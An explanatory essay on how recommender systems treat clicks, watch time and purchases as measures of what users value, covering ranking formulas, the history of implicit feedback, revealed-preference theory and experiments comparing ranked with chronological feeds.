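# Clicks, watch time and purchases as measures of what people value in recommender systems

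## What do recommender systems measure, and what makes a measure of value thin or thick?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees on a platform, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the next video on YouTube or the products on an Amazon page. Platforms use these systems because they have far more material than anyone could look through. Most large recommender systems predict how likely a user is to click on, watch, share or buy each item, and rank the items by those predictions.

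This practice rests on the assumption that what people do with an item shows what it is worth to them. Often it does. Someone who plays the same album every week for a year almost certainly likes it. But people also open articles they regret opening and sit through arguments they would rather have missed, and a log of clicks and minutes looks much the same in either case. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about how much this matters and what platforms could measure instead.

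*Recommender Systems*, an introduction to the field by Castells and Jannach (2023), sets out the standard formulation, in which a utility function f takes a user u and an item i and returns a number, f(u, i). The system recommends to u the item with the highest number, or the top ten or twenty if it has a list to fill. The definition does not specify what utility is, whose utility counts (the provider's profit can enter the function too), or how to measure it. Early research systems used star ratings. Researchers now work mostly with "implicit feedback", which in its simplest form is a table with a 1 wherever a user has viewed or bought an item and a blank everywhere else. Castells and Jannach point out that a past purchase does not necessarily mean the buyer liked the item.

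### The four stages

Platforms keep their exact algorithms secret, but the general design is known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs it as a four-stage pipeline, using company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the same four stages.

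The first step is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them to be ranked lower later. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool, which can contain billions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. This step has to be fast and use little computation. On a service where people follow accounts, the candidates are mostly recent posts from those accounts. On YouTube's homepage, a smaller, less precise version of the ranking model picks them.

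In the ranking stage, the system gives each candidate item a score, meant to capture the value of showing it to that user at that moment, and sorts the items by score. Because it scores each item separately, the top ten may all be about the same political dispute. Re-ranking therefore adjusts the order by considering the whole list. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalises successive posts from the same account. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that such adjustments have a commercial motive, because a monotonous feed may hold people's attention better in the short term but spoil the service for them in the long term.

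These boundaries are less clear in real systems. X, formerly Twitter, published a large update to the code of its "For You" feed in August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of that code, traces a single request through it. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts and keeps 50 after scoring. It then checks whether it may show each of them, and 35 reach the screen, so part of X's moderation happens after ranking. When several posts by one author are candidates, the second keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and the third 43.75 per cent.

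### The scoring formula

The ranking stage is where a measure of value enters. Its core is a scoring formula, a weighted sum of predictions. Thorburn and colleagues call it a "value model", and Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, quotes their simplified version:

Score = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time)
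− 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the probability that this user will like this post if it appears on the screen, and the terms for comments and shares work the same way. Dwell time is the time a user spends looking at an item. Machine-learning models trained on records of users' past behavior make these predictions, and their builders judge the models by accuracy alone. The weights express how much a comment or a share is supposed to be worth, which predictive accuracy cannot determine.

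Two invented posts illustrate the arithmetic. One is a provocation in which a stranger insults the user's home town, and the other is a friend's news that she has found a job. Suppose the models predict the figures below, with dwell time in minutes, and neither post receives a penalty.

| Term | Weight | Provocation: prediction | Provocation: points | Friend's news: prediction | Friend's news: points |
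|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Share | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| **Score** | | | **2.55** | | **1.69** |

The provocation still ranks above the friend's news, even though the user is six times as likely to like the news. Most of its lead comes from the user looking at it for twelve seconds longer. Without dwell time, it would still lead by 0.55 to 0.49, because comments and shares carry more weight than likes and the provocation draws more of both.

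The penalties can reverse this order. If a classifier gave the provocation a 9 per cent probability of being clickbait, the post would lose 0.9 points and drop to 1.65, just below the friend's news. Thorburn and colleagues insist, because of terms like this, that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. A group of people who work on these systems, several from Instagram's policy staff, made the same complaint about their critics in Lawfare, a site on law and security. They wrote that recommenders also use survey responses, the freshness of a post and other signals.

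The formula in Brown's article is an illustration, but X uses one of the same form, and its weights are public. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reported the August weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, about 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying the link to a post. According to JOPR's reading of the code, these weights multiply predicted probabilities. People copy links far less often than they like posts, so copying a link needs a large weight to affect the ranking. Because a weight reflects both how much X values an action and how rare the action is, Hutchinson's claim that X values a copied link forty times as highly as a like does not follow from the weights alone.

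If we count a share as a repost and add X's 0.004 points per second of dwell time, the invented provocation again outscores the friend's post under those August weights, by about 0.67 to 0.38, mostly because of replies. But X also has a bonus for original posts between people who follow each other, which raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. If the friend's post qualifies, it scores about 0.83 and ranks first. This comparison is rough because it uses only four of the roughly sixty predictions X's model makes for each post. Still, the two posts and the user's predicted reactions are the same with and without the bonus, so the order reversed because of X's decision about how much a reply between mutual followers should count.

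The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed in 2023, when Twitter first released its ranking code, that platforms often adjust their weights. They still do. In *X AI Algorithm Update*, a December 2026 thread that follows each release of X's code, Mick put the weight of a like at 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" at 55.72, up from 43.2 in August. Some changes have mundane reasons. Thorburn and colleagues explain that if designers enlarge the like button, people press it more and each press becomes a weaker sign of value.

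### What the numbers stand for

An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. Nora watches videos on an app for forty minutes one evening. She spends about half that time on clips her sister, who lives abroad, has sent her, and the two of them swap jokes about the clips as she watches. She spends the rest on videos of strangers arguing in car parks, which the app plays next.

Engagement is any recorded action on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment, a share, a minute watched or a purchase. Nora's forty minutes count as engagement, and so do her jokes if she types them as comments in the app. Retention is whether users keep coming back. When Nora opens the app again on Wednesday, it counts her as a daily active user. Some platforms treat retention as the overriding goal and choose the weights in the scoring formula to serve it. Thorburn and colleagues give LinkedIn and Google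 as examples.

Both quantities are proxies, which are measurable quantities that people use in place of ones they cannot measure directly. The app's servers record the minutes, but no instrument records what the evening was worth to Nora. Ziv Epstein, who led a study of X feeds described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), says platforms use engagement to assess interest because it is easy to measure.

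Inferring what Nora wants from the minutes she watches treats those minutes as a revealed preference, meaning what a person is taken to want based on what they choose or do. By that measure, she wants her sister's clips about as much as car-park arguments. This inference is less reliable than it seems. Brown imagines a man who scrolls past one video and stops at another for twelve seconds, and gives six possible explanations. These include that he enjoyed the video and wants more like it, that it caught his eye although he thinks such videos are a waste of time, that he hated it, and that he never watched it because his wife had started talking to him. The log would show twelve seconds in every case. Brown adds that such a pause barely counts as a decision, so it is odd to treat it as a choice.

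A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. Suppose the app shows Nora a one-question survey and she asks for fewer arguments. Her answer is a different kind of evidence from her behavior, and it has its own faults, since she may tap an answer just to dismiss the survey or choose the one that sounds respectable.

Nora's reflective preference is what she would endorse wanting after thinking about it. Brown, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, writes about second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have certain other desires. Nora might decide on reflection that the arguments leave her irritable and that she would be glad to lose the taste for them. But reflection can also support the impulse. She might equally decide that twenty minutes of nonsense after work does her no harm, in which case her watch time was a more accurate measure of her preference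 than her survey answer. Neither the log nor the survey directly measures her reflective preference.

### Thin and thick

Philosophers call evaluative concepts such as "good" and "right" thin because they express approval but convey little else. Concepts such as "cruel" and "generous" are thick because they describe as well as evaluate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, calling an act selfish both criticizes it and reports that someone put themselves ahead of others. Anthropologists apply the same two words to descriptions. In *Thick Description*, Geertz borrows a case from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in which two boys contract their right eyelids, one from a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record identical movements. Only a thick description, which includes the winker's purpose and the social code he is using,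 can distinguish them, and it need not praise or blame either boy.

"Watched for forty minutes" is a thin measure because it records that Nora kept watching, but not why she did or what it meant to her. "Kept me close to my sister" is thick in both senses, since it explains what the clips did for the two of them and treats that as good. It can also be used to judge new cases, which the minutes can't. A phone call would have kept Nora close to her sister too, but forty more minutes of car-park arguments would not. Measures that aren't behavioural can also be thin, such as a rating of four stars out of five that Nora gives the evening.

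A platform can easily collect a thin measure from every user and add it up, which nobody yet knows how to do with closeness between sisters. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems and institutions should work with "thick models of value", structured representations that include the reasons behind what people value. It describes how a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes engagement metrics for the recommender, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. At each step the figure becomes easier to compare but captures less of what the user cared about. How much people lose when forty minutes of watching stands in for closeness to a sister depends largely on whether the two still rise together once a platform tries to increase watch time.

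## How did clicks, watch time and purchases come to stand for what people want?

The first recommender systems relied on opinions that people gave on purpose. These were already a proxy for value, but they were at least people's own judgments. In 1992 researchers at Xerox PARC described Tapestry, an email filter that let readers draw on one another's ratings of messages. Castells and Jannach trace the modern field to Tapestry and to GroupLens, a 1994 system for Usenet, a network of internet discussion groups. GroupLens compared readers' ratings and recommended articles to each reader that people with similar past ratings had rated highly. Researchers call this method collaborative filtering.

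*GroupLens* (Konstan, Miller and colleagues, 1997) describes a public trial in 1996 in which ratings proved useful but scarce. Over seven weeks, 250 volunteers entered 47,569 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Personal predictions were more accurate than average ratings, especially where tastes differed. In a recipe group, an article's average rating correlated at only 0.05 with a given reader's opinion of it, compared with 0.33 for the personal prediction. Yet in the busiest groups people rated as few as 1 to 2 per cent of the articles, although a rating took at most one extra keystroke. More than half of those who signed up stopped rating actively after a couple of weeks.

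Collaborative filtering works badly when ratings are scarce. It can compare two readers only on articles that both have rated, and it cannot predict anything about a new article until somebody rates it. Nichols (1998) argued in *Implicit Rating and Filtering* that the effort of rating a document may outweigh any benefit to the reader.

### Reading time in place of ratings

Researchers had already begun to look for evidence of readers' interests that required no extra effort from them. Morita and Shinoda (1994), in *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval*, objected that filtering depended too heavily on people describing their own interests, so they timed the reading of eight Usenet users for six weeks instead. According to Oard and Kim's 2001 review of this work, *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior*, reading time had a strong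 positive correlation with explicit ratings. In a simulation, a filter that treated every message read for more than 20 seconds as relevant did better than one that used the readers' own ratings. It found more of the relevant messages, and a larger share of the messages it selected were relevant.

That result came from only eight readers, but the GroupLens trial supported it. Konstan and colleagues found that predictions based on reading time were nearly as accurate as those based on ratings, and that the link between time and ratings held regardless of an article's length. Reading time also gave them far more data than ratings did. They concluded that such "implicit ratings" would be critical to persuading people to use the system.

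Both studies checked reading time against readers' ratings. Researchers accepted reading time as a measure because it matched the ratings, which were themselves only a proxy for what readers valued. Oard and Kim (1998), in *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, identified two ways to use such behavior. A designer could convert it into estimated ratings and then predict ratings for new items, or predict the behavior itself and then infer the item's value from that prediction.

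The second way makes it easy to skip the last step. Oard and Kim cite an earlier Usenet filter by Curt Stevens, which predicted how long someone would spend on a new article and then looked for articles with long predicted times. They call this a "degenerate" form of inference because it assumes that longer is better. The dwell-time term in the previous section's scoring formula relies on the same assumption, since it turns predicted minutes directly into points.

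There was some early evidence against relying on reading time alone. Oard and Kim's review describes experiments with journal articles in which every document people printed was relevant, even though they had spent very little time reading many of them. People may well print an article to read it later.

### Purchases at Amazon

In the early 2000s, Amazon's main difficulty was computation. It had more than 29 million customers and several million products, so comparing each customer with all the others while a page loaded was impractical. *Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) described a method that compares products instead. For each product, the system goes through the customers who bought it and records what else they bought. It does this slow work in advance and stores the results in a table. When a customer arrives, the system only has to look up products related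 to those the customer has already bought or rated.

The usual measure of how closely two products are related is the cosine between their lists of buyers. If the lists simply record who bought what, the formula is

similarity(A, B) = (customers who bought both) ÷ √(buyers of A × buyers of B)

Suppose 100 people bought a book on knots, 400 bought a book on sailing and 50 bought both. The similarity between the two books is 50 ÷ √(100 × 400), or 0.25. If 50 of the knot buyers also bought a thriller that sold 10,000 copies, its similarity to the knot book is 0.05. Dividing by the number of buyers keeps bestsellers from appearing beside every other book. The method could make good recommendations from as few as two or three items, which helped with new customers.

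Purchases are appealing as evidence of what people value because people give something up to make them. Oard and Kim called them "extremely strong evidence" of value where items are priced individually. Purchases also seem to be more informative than page views, at least for a shop that wants to sell more. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) describes a field test at an online DVD retailer in which recommendations based on purchases raised sales by 35 per cent compared with no recommendations. Recommendations based on what people had viewed produced a much smaller rise, which was not statistically significant.

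Amazon still let customers rate products, but Linden and colleagues reported click-through rates (the share of displayed recommendations that people click) and conversion rates (the share of visits or clicks that end in a sale). They introduced these as measures of advertising effectiveness and called recommendation "an effective form of targeted marketing". This was natural for a shop, which treated purchases as evidence of what customers wanted and also hoped to bring them about.

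### Watching television: preference and confidence

Viewers do not buy individual programmes on ordinary television and rarely rate them, so Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), had to build a television recommender from viewing records alone. They cautioned that a set may be on while the viewer sleeps, or may have been left on the same channel after the previous show. A viewer who has never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it.

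Their solution was to derive two numbers from each record. Let r be the number of times a viewer has watched a show in full, so that 0.7 means 70 per cent of it and 2 means twice. Then

preference p = 1 if r is above 0, and 0 otherwise
confidence c = 1 + α × r

The constant α controls how quickly confidence grows. A value of 40 worked well in their experiments, and gives these results:

| Viewing record | r | Preference p | Confidence c |
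|---|---|---|---|
| Never watched | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Watched 70 per cent once | 0.7 | 1 | 29 |
| Watched in full once | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Watched in full ten times | 10 | 1 | 401 |

The model describes each viewer and each show by a short list of numbers, called factors, and multiplies the two lists together to predict p. It chooses the factors that make the following total as small as possible:

sum over all viewers and shows of c × (p − predicted p)² + λ × (sum of the squared factors)

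The λ term penalizes extreme factors to keep the model from fitting the records too closely. A wrong prediction about a show someone has watched ten times is weighted almost ten times as heavily as the same error about a show watched once. Pairs of a person and a show they have never watched are also included, at the lowest confidence, because most of the shows a person dislikes are among those they have never watched. A model trained only on completed viewings would have no negative evidence.

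Hu and colleagues treat the preference as the same for one viewing as for ten. They write, "A larger value is not indicating a higher preference." Someone may watch their favorite film only once, but watch a series they only quite like every week. Repeated viewing makes it likely that the person didn't watch the show by accident, but it doesn't show how much they liked it.

The amount of viewing still affects the ranking somewhat. In the simplest case, with one viewer and one show, where the show's factor is fixed at 1 and λ is 10, the predicted preference is c ÷ (c + 10), which is 0.80 after one viewing and 0.98 after ten. The model recommends the shows with the highest predictions, so shows similar to the weekly series may well rank higher. But the predictions level off near 1, and no amount of viewing can make one show count for ten times as much as another.

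### Netflix stops predicting stars

Netflix, unlike television, had viewers' ratings, and in 2006 it offered $1 million to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its rating predictions by 10 per cent. The contest measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual star ratings. Xavier Amatriain, who worked on the company's recommendations, later described rating accuracy as a "proxy question" that was easier to evaluate than whether recommendations were good. He recounts in *Big & Personal* (2013) that Netflix used two algorithms from the first year's leading entry, but did not adopt the full ensemble of hundreds of models that eventually won the prize, because the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work.

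By then ratings looked less attractive for two reasons. First, they are noisy. The same person may rate the same film differently on different days, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Amatriain notes that this limit was close to the prize threshold. Second, the business had changed. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, explain that when Netflix sent DVDs by post, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched the film. Once members streamed films, the company knew what they watched, on which device and at what time of day, and which recommendations they had ignored.

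Netflix therefore moved to ranking titles by how likely a member was to play and enjoy them. Amatriain gives a simple version of the new formula:

score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × predicted rating + b

The predicted rating, which was the contest's only target, is now one input. A machine-learning system learns the weights w₁ and w₂ from examples in members' past behavior. The constant b does not affect the order.

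The company also needed a way to tell whether a new algorithm was better. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that because Netflix's revenue comes from monthly subscriptions that members can easily cancel, raising revenue by improving the product is "fairly equivalent" to raising the value members get from it. They therefore see retention as the best measure. But few members leave in any month, and if half the members in a test stay, Netflix needs roughly two million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Viewing hours respond sooner, and Netflix had found that increases in them were strongly correlated with increases in retention. It therefore ran tests for two to six months and looked at both measures.

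This is a reasoned case for measuring behavior, and it depends on members being able to cancel easily. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also admit that counting hours gives "far too much credit" to long series, since one good recommendation can lead to a single film or to sixty episodes. Counting the different titles a member tries probably gives long series too little credit. Hu and colleagues had raised a similar problem with the film watched once, but here the company uses hours to help decide which algorithm to keep.

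### From clicks to minutes and comments

Advertising-funded sites had no subscription cancellations to measure, so they usually measured clicks, which are plentiful and can be recorded immediately. An early study that Jannach and Jugovac review, for instance, found that personalised recommendations on Google News got 38 per cent more clicks than a list of popular stories. But users click before they have seen the item, so a click mainly reflects the appeal of the headline or thumbnail. YouTube's engineers tried to correct for this by counting "long" clicks, where the viewer went on to watch a certain fraction of the video.

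In 2012 YouTube began to rank videos by a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term, according to the company's own account, published in 2021 by Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, and summarised in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers what they thought of a video. Few people answer, so it trained a model to predict what everyone else would have said, and a 2019 paper from the company describes using such predictions in ranking. YouTube had thus returned to ratings, and used predictions to make up for missing answers, which had also been a problem for GroupLens.

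Facebook made a different correction in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. To measure these interactions, Facebook gave a like 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without added text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how the people involved were connected, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 from internal documents. A comment takes more effort than a like and involves somebody else, so it was a plausible sign of a meaningful exchange, but the points did not depend on whether the comment was friendly. In 2021 Facebook removed all the weight it had given to predicted comments and shares on political posts, according to an internal statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

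Short-video apps had less use for clicks, because the next video starts by itself and the viewer's main decision is when to swipe it away. In December 2021 the New York Times described an internal TikTok document that gave a simplified scoring formula:

Score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P stands for a predicted probability, E for an expected amount and V for the value TikTok assigns to each. According to the document, the company's ultimate goal was to gain more daily active users, which it pursued by increasing retention and time spent.

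The distinction between confidence and liking has largely disappeared here. In the 2008 method, a second viewing increased the system's confidence in a preference it had already recorded. In TikTok's formula, doubling the expected playtime doubles the points that playtime contributes, and no term represents how likely it is that the playtime reflects liking. YouTube's long clicks were closer to the 2008 method because they counted a view once it passed a threshold and ignored any watching after that. Companies may well make adjustments they don't publish, but the public formulas mostly treat more watching as more value.

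### Keeping users as the goal

The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who did fieldwork with developers of recommender systems in the United States, links these changes to a shift in what the developers thought the systems were for. *Captivating algorithms* (Seaver, 2018) reports that they tended to describe their purpose as "hooking" people, meaning enticing them to use a service often or for a long time, and compares the systems to traps. A *Book Review* (2024) of Seaver's later book, *Computing Taste*, summarises its account of how developers first justified recommendation as help for people with too much to choose from, and later as a way to capture and retain users. The Netflix Prize is a key example in that account because its goal, predicting ratings accurately, was the one the industry then left behind.

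Seaver's evidence concerns how developers talk and think, and it fits the Netflix papers well. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write of winning "moments of truth", when a member who doesn't find something engaging within seconds may leave for another service. But they would dispute the comparison with a trap, because they regard a member's decision to stay as a sign that the service is worth the money. The field also did not move neatly from helping users to keeping them. Amazon was treating recommendations as marketing in 2003, three years before the Netflix Prize began, and several of the GroupLens researchers had founded a company to sell their software by 1997.

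Retention usually affects a ranking indirectly. Drawing on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective within a company. At the top are company-wide goals such as daily active users or revenue. Teams then have goals for six to twelve months, which they check against a holdout group of users who do not get the new features. To decide whether to launch a change, they look at an experiment that typically lasts one or two weeks. The lowest level is the scoring formula. A platform may therefore aim for retention but rank by clicks and comments. There was no consensus at the workshop on how to choose the formula's weights so that the ranking best serves retention.

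### What the platforms said in 2025 and 2026

The large platforms still describe their rankings mainly in terms of engagement. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in January 2025 that the most important signals there were watch time, likes and "sends", meaning posts forwarded to someone else. In July 2025 Meta told investors that better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5 per cent and on Instagram by 6 per cent in the second quarter. Mosseri was describing inputs to the ranking and Meta was reporting a result, but all of the measures are behavioral.

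X has published the most detail, including the August 2026 weights given in the previous section. No other large platform has made its current weights public in this way, so outsiders cannot say how typical X's are.

X has also changed the kind of model that makes the predictions. When it published its new ranking code in January 2026, the company said it had removed its hand-built features and now relied on a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, adapted from xAI's Grok. The model uses a user's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict how that user will respond to each candidate post. X borrowed the architecture of a language model but trained it to predict engagement, not to judge which posts are worth reading, and those predictions still go into a scoring formula.

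## When is behaviour good evidence of what a person wants?

Platforms came to rely on clicks and watch time largely because this data was plentiful. Economists had a more principled reason for judging what people want by what they do. They used to explain choices by the pleasure people expected from them, but they could not measure pleasure accurately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should therefore ask only which of two things a person ranks higher. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference by choice alone, so that economists would not need to mention states of mind.

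### Samuelson's revealed preference

Samuelson's theory starts from what a shopper could have bought. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, the first is "revealed preferred" to the second, as Da Silva and Bonini, in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, put it. At the prices on the day:

basket x is revealed preferred to basket y if she buys x and cost of x ≥ cost of y

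Laffont (2018), in *Revelation of Preferences*, adds that a rational consumer must value any cheaper basket less than the one they chose.

So far nothing could count against the theory, because every purchase reveals some preference or other. A consistency condition, known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, makes it testable. If x is revealed preferred to y, the shopper must never buy y when she can afford x. Here is an invented shopper who breaks the rule:

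| Week | Price of a film | Price of an album | She buys | She pays | The other week's basket would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 films, 4 albums | £10 | £8 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 films, 2 albums | £10 | £8 |

In week 1 she turned down the film-heavy basket even though it was cheaper than the one she bought, and in week 2 she bought it even though the other basket was cheaper. No single ranking of the two baskets explains both purchases, so either her tastes changed or her purchases don't follow a stable preference.

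A person's choices can avoid direct reversals and still not form a ranking. A stamp collector might prefer stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses this example to explain why philosophers regard such cycles as irrational. If she will pay 10 cents for each swap she prefers, a dealer can trade her from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, leaving her with her original stamp and 30 cents less. Stronger versions of Samuelson's condition therefore rule out cycles of any length.

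If a person's choices pass these stronger tests, an economist can describe them as if the person were maximizing a utility function. The standard definition of a recommender system includes a utility function without specifying it, and this is one way to specify it. A feed has no prices, but its users have a limited amount of time. If Nora spends twenty minutes on car-park arguments when she could have called her sister, an economist using this theory would infer that she preferred the arguments.

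A man who buys cigarettes whenever he can afford them easily passes these consistency tests, even if he wishes he didn't smoke. Passing shows that a person's choices fit some ranking, but not that the person would endorse that ranking or that it is good for them.

Scholars also disagree about how literally economists take Samuelson's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most economists did not follow him and still think of preferences as something in the mind. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) calls the behavioural view the dominant orthodoxy and argues against it. A complete record of choices can't be wrong about what people prefer if preference means choice, but if preferences are mental, the record is only evidence of them and may mislead. To justify relying on behaviour, platforms need only the weaker claim that it is usually better evidence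 than anything else they could collect.

### The practical case

Behaviour can be useful evidence of what people want because it is abundant, as the early experiments with reading time found, and because it comes from people who would never answer a survey. However, it is not a perfectly representative sample. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users and items often accounts for most of a platform's engagement.

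Behaviour is also harder to fake than a survey answer. Anyone can say in a survey that they love documentaries, but watching one takes an hour that they can't use for anything else. Consistent with this, platform staff at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had seen that actions that took more effort or showed clearer intent, such as writing a long comment, bookmarking a post or registering for an event, tended to be better predictors of whether people would keep using the service.

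Relying on behaviour protects a platform against users who misdescribe themselves, but less against people who set out to attract clicks. In 2019 Facebook found that foreign administrators, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already drawn a lot of engagement, so readers' genuine clicks rewarded them for working out what gets clicked.

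The last argument for relying on behaviour is that it lets users judge for themselves what is worth watching. A platform with a billion users can't sensibly decide for them whether wrestling is worth less than opera. If it ranks by what each person watches, wrestling fans get wrestling without anyone at the company having to approve. This is the most attractive part of the case, because the alternatives can easily lead a company to impose its staff's tastes on everyone else. Someone still has to decide how much a comment counts relative to a like, but that is a more modest judgment than deciding whether wrestling is worthwhile.

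### What happens when the ranking is switched off

If people use a platform less without engagement-based ranking, that suggests the ranking gives them something they want. To test whether they do use it less, several experiments have given some users a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first.

Twitter ran the longest of these experiments. From June 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of accounts on a chronological feed without algorithmic recommendations, and assigned another 4 per cent to a comparison group that had them (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*). Accounts stayed in their group for as long as they existed. *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) analyzed data from November 2021, when users in the chronological group saw about 38 per cent fewer posts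 a day. Such a large gap after five years is hard to attribute to the novelty of a changed feed. Part of it may be mechanical, because a feed limited to followed accounts can run out of new posts.

Bandy and Lazovich focused mainly on posts that were abusive but broke no rules. These made up a slightly smaller share of the ranked feed, but people with ranked feeds saw more of them in total because they saw so many more posts. Cunningham and colleagues put the share about 8 per cent higher in the chronological group. Because that group saw 38 per cent fewer posts, it saw roughly a third fewer abusive posts a day. Whether ranking made Twitter nastier for its users therefore depends on whether nastiness is measured by the share of abusive posts or the total.

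The best-known test took place on Meta's platforms during the 2020 American election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting users to chronological feeds for three months and left the rest on the default ranking. The study covered 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works. In the chronological group, average time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram.

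The chronological feeds were not obviously better for people in other ways. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram, and political content increased on both. But people on Facebook also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and politically mixed sources. Guess and colleagues detected no effect on polarization, political knowledge or the other key attitudes they measured.

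These results give considerable support to defenders of behavioral ranking. People were free to leave under either system, and they stayed longer with the ranked feed. The unranked feed showed them more unreliable material. Removing the algorithm for three months also did not make them noticeably less polarized, which counts against critics' claim that it causes polarization.

The experiments are less clear about the effect of ranking by engagement itself. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the default rankings also contained many other terms, including measures of quality, so the simple feed may have shown more untrustworthy content because it lacked those terms. Because the experiments compare a platform's whole ranking system with a very simple feed, they can't show whether ranking by predicted clicks and time spent works better than a ranking with different goals.

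### Why staying longer is not proof of benefit

People sometimes use a service more because it has got worse. Jannach and Jugovac describe a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug made the results much worse. The number of different searches per user went up because people had to search again to find what they were looking for. In a short test, the buggy version would have scored higher on a measure based on usage. In the long run, users would presumably have gone to a competitor, which is why defenders of behavioural measures prefer retention to activity.

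Feeds can produce a similar effect when people find something unpleasant hard to ignore. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For about half of them, it also hid posts and comments that at least three in ten readers would probably call toxic. Over six weeks, this removed 7 per cent of what they would have seen. This group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, a fall of 9 per cent, and 1.8 more minutes on other sites such as Reddit.

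Hiding the toxic posts led people to use the platforms less and look for something else, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reject the simple revealed-preference inference that this made them worse off. They imagine a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist opening the comments under them and perhaps replying. More toxic posts would keep this user on the site for longer and leave them worse off.

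Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then tested the idea in an online survey of 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. The researchers also asked how much participants would need to be paid to read similar posts in future. There was suggestive evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one. The amount did not differ significantly between a profane post and its clean version, and participants found the profane one more entertaining.

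The second measure in that survey is also based on choice. People are asked for the lowest payment they would accept, so they have to compare a known kind of post with a sum of money. This is much closer to what Samuelson had in mind than counting clicks is. A defender of revealed preference could accept the whole experiment and conclude that platforms have been measuring the wrong choices.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports another conflict between two kinds of behavior, in this case which feed people chose and how much they engaged. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the experiment. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, which they must have actively chosen because the algorithmic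 feed was the default. Yet those who were moved to the algorithmic feed engaged more. About 82 per cent of them said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

These users chose one feed but used the algorithmic one more, so if behavior reveals preference, they revealed a preference for each. Their original choice of setting is arguably the better evidence because it was deliberate and concerned the feed as a whole, while the extra use built up one post at a time. But people also choose a setting once and forget about it, and some of these users may have found that they liked the algorithm.

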